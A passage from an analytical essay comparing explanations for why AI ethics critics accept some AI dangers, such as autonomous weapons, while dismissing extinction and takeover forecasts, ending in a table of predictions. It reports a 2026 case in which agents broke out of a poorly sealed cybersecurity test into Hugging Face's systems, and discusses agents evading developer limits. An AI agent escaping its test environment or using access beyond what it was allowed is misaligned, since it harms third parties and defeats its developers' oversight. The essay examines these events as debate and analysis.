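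The explanation also leaves unclear how much the deployer must intend. If the deployer has to want the harm, the explanation cannot account for why critics accept the danger of Sharkey's accidental war, which no army wants. If it is enough that somebody deployed the system, critics should also accept the danger of a takeover by AI that OpenAI or Anthropic had built, since they distrust those companies too. They accept the first danger and reject the second, so something else must separate the two, most likely how capable the machines would have to be.

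### Whether the tests of 2025 and 2026 changed minds

If critics accept a danger once its components have been demonstrated, recent evidence should have changed some of their minds. During 2025 and 2026, capable AI agents sometimes got around limits their developers had set in tests. In the best-known case, in the news by late July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The extinction warning made headlines again that September, and *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) described a rise in public questions about AI killing people.

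Two AI ethics researchers had already shown concern about autonomous agents. Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's ethical AI team with Timnit Gebru, was the first author of *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, which appeared in February 2025, before most of the tests. Lazar's warning followed in June, but he and Dubber had presented the ideas at a conference in 2024. The tests may have confirmed Mitchell's and Lazar's worries without causing them. No well-known AI ethics critic seems to have said that the tests changed their mind about extinction. Yoshua Bengio did change his mind, but he had done so by 2023.

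Khlaaf's views are the easiest to follow over time because the AI Now Institute keeps a dated list of its staff's press appearances. On 24 July 2026 she told NBC News that the break-in came from giving the AI "a task with poor parameters" and was not a case of AI acting without human control. The same day she told TIME that the test environment had never been properly sealed, since the models could connect to a service for downloading software. According to the AI Now Institute, she said in September that ordinary security engineering would have stopped the agents well before they reached Hugging Face's data. In October her colleague Boyan Milanov blamed AI companies for neglecting standard security.

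Khlaaf may well be right that better engineering would have prevented the break-in. But the cause she describes, a task with poor parameters, is close to what the forecasters fear. Walsh describes Nick Bostrom's paperclip machine in similar terms, as the "perfect execution of improperly specified objectives". Khlaaf expects competent engineers to contain such a fault, whereas the forecasters expect a sufficiently capable machine to get past them.

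She has also objected that nobody can test the extinction claim. "You need to be able to prove or disprove them," she told CNN in September about scientific claims. This objection is strong against forecasts like Hubinger's, because everyone being alive in ten years would not refute a 10 per cent chance. It is weaker against the intermediate steps the forecasters predict. They say that agents will sometimes evade the limits people set for them. Anyone can test that prediction, and in 2026 some agents evaded their limits.

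Khlaaf's worry about weapons did not lessen. She told Nature in September that AI's unreliability in life-or-death settings concerned her much more than the threat of human extinction, which she called "fear-mongering". On 1 December she joined a BBC programme about whether people can control autonomous weapons. Like O'Sullivan, she is therefore an AI ethics critic whose views on both subjects can be dated, though her concern about the weapons does not establish that she wants a ban.

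These reactions do not refute the idea that demonstrated components persuade people, because the agents had shown only that they could break out of a badly sealed test, which is far short of taking over the world. But if supporters of the idea excuse every unmoved critic this way, no evidence could count against it. If the idea is right, critics should at least accept the danger that the tests did demonstrate. The AI Now Institute does accept it, though it calls the danger negligent engineering while others call it loss of control.

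### Other explanations

Critics may care less about the features of a forecast than about who made it. Dubber and Lazar note that the ICRC, the UN and Human Rights Watch have all studied autonomous weapons and raised legal and accountability concerns. Most AI ethics critics have reason to trust those bodies. AI companies, however, helped to publicise the warnings about biology and extinction, and Milanov argued in September 2026 that those companies ask for regulation to set their own standards. Trust in the sponsors explains the evidence on biology, nuclear command and takeover about as well as the presence of a concrete mechanism does. It does not explain why Sharkey campaigned for years before the human rights groups agreed to help, or why Walsh promoted a letter hosted by the Future of Life Institute.

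Critics may also accept a danger more readily when its victims are identifiable. This fits their attention to Gaza, but autonomous weapons had no known victims in 2007, and a nuclear war would kill people of every kind. The availability of a remedy might matter too, since campaigners against autonomous weapons could ask for a treaty like those on landmines and blinding lasers. The agreement between Biden and Xi fits this explanation. Dubber and Lazar's position does not, because they accept the danger of escaped agents but argue that a ban on them would fail.

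Group loyalty is also plausible, because AI ethics and AI safety researchers have quarrelled in public for years, and people tend to share their colleagues' views. But if critics simply opposed whatever AI safety researchers feared, they would have turned against the campaign against autonomous weapons, which the Future of Life Institute helped fund. Loyalty may still influence how they describe events like the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody appears to have measured any of these influences on AI ethics critics.

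### Predictions, reasons and causes

| Explanation | What it predicts | What critics have said | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody wants the harm | They accept AI-assisted biological weapons and reject accidents | Khlaaf and colleagues doubted the biological danger; Sharkey accepted accidental war | Poor |
| An institution they distrust fields the system | They accept AI in nuclear command, escaped agents and takeover by a company's AI | They accept the danger in defence systems and reject takeover; Lazar accepts escaped agents | Mixed |
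| Concrete mechanism with demonstrated parts | They accept nuclear command and most of the case about agents, and doubt biology and takeover | Broadly as predicted, though Khlaaf plays down the escape of agents | Good, from few statements |
| Military precedent | They accept biology and nuclear command, and reject takeover | They doubted biology | Mixed |
| New demonstrations change minds | Some accept more after the tests of 2025 and 2026 | Lazar and Mitchell were worried earlier; Khlaaf did not move | Weak |
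| Trusted sponsors | They accept what human rights and disarmament groups endorse | Fits most cases, but not Sharkey's early campaign or Lazar's warning | Good, with exceptions |

Two of the explanations are that critics accept a predicted harm because its mechanism is concrete, or because they trust the groups warning about it. Of these harms, only the escaped agent could help tell the two explanations apart, because its steps are fairly concrete and no human rights group backs the warning. Lazar accepted the danger and Khlaaf mostly did not, but two people are too few to show which explanation is right.

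Even an explanation that fits the critics' judgments well would not show whether those judgments are right. The steps of a mechanism are a reason to believe a forecast because people can check them one by one, but detail alone is not. Walsh ordered his extinction scenarios from vague to precise and judged the more precise ones more probable. These seem to include engineered pandemics and nuclear miscalculation, judging by Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?*. But a pandemic that starts in a particular laboratory can never be more probable than a pandemic that starts anywhere. The detailed version deserves more belief only if someone has checked the details and found that they hold.

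A known deployer and a military precedent are also reasons to believe a harm is likely, since they are evidence of what armies want and have done before. Identifiable victims are a reason to care about a harm but don't make it more likely. Approval from Human Rights Watch is some evidence for a claim, because its researchers investigate before they publish, but approval from friends is very little evidence.

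The best evidence of what actually convinced someone comes from people who have described changing their minds. Military plans first alarmed Sharkey, so evidence about the deployer moved him. O'Sullivan became alarmed when she learned what engineers could already build, which suggests that the mechanism persuaded her. But by then she also worked for a company that was helping the Pentagon, and her account cannot show whether the mechanism or the deployer mattered more.
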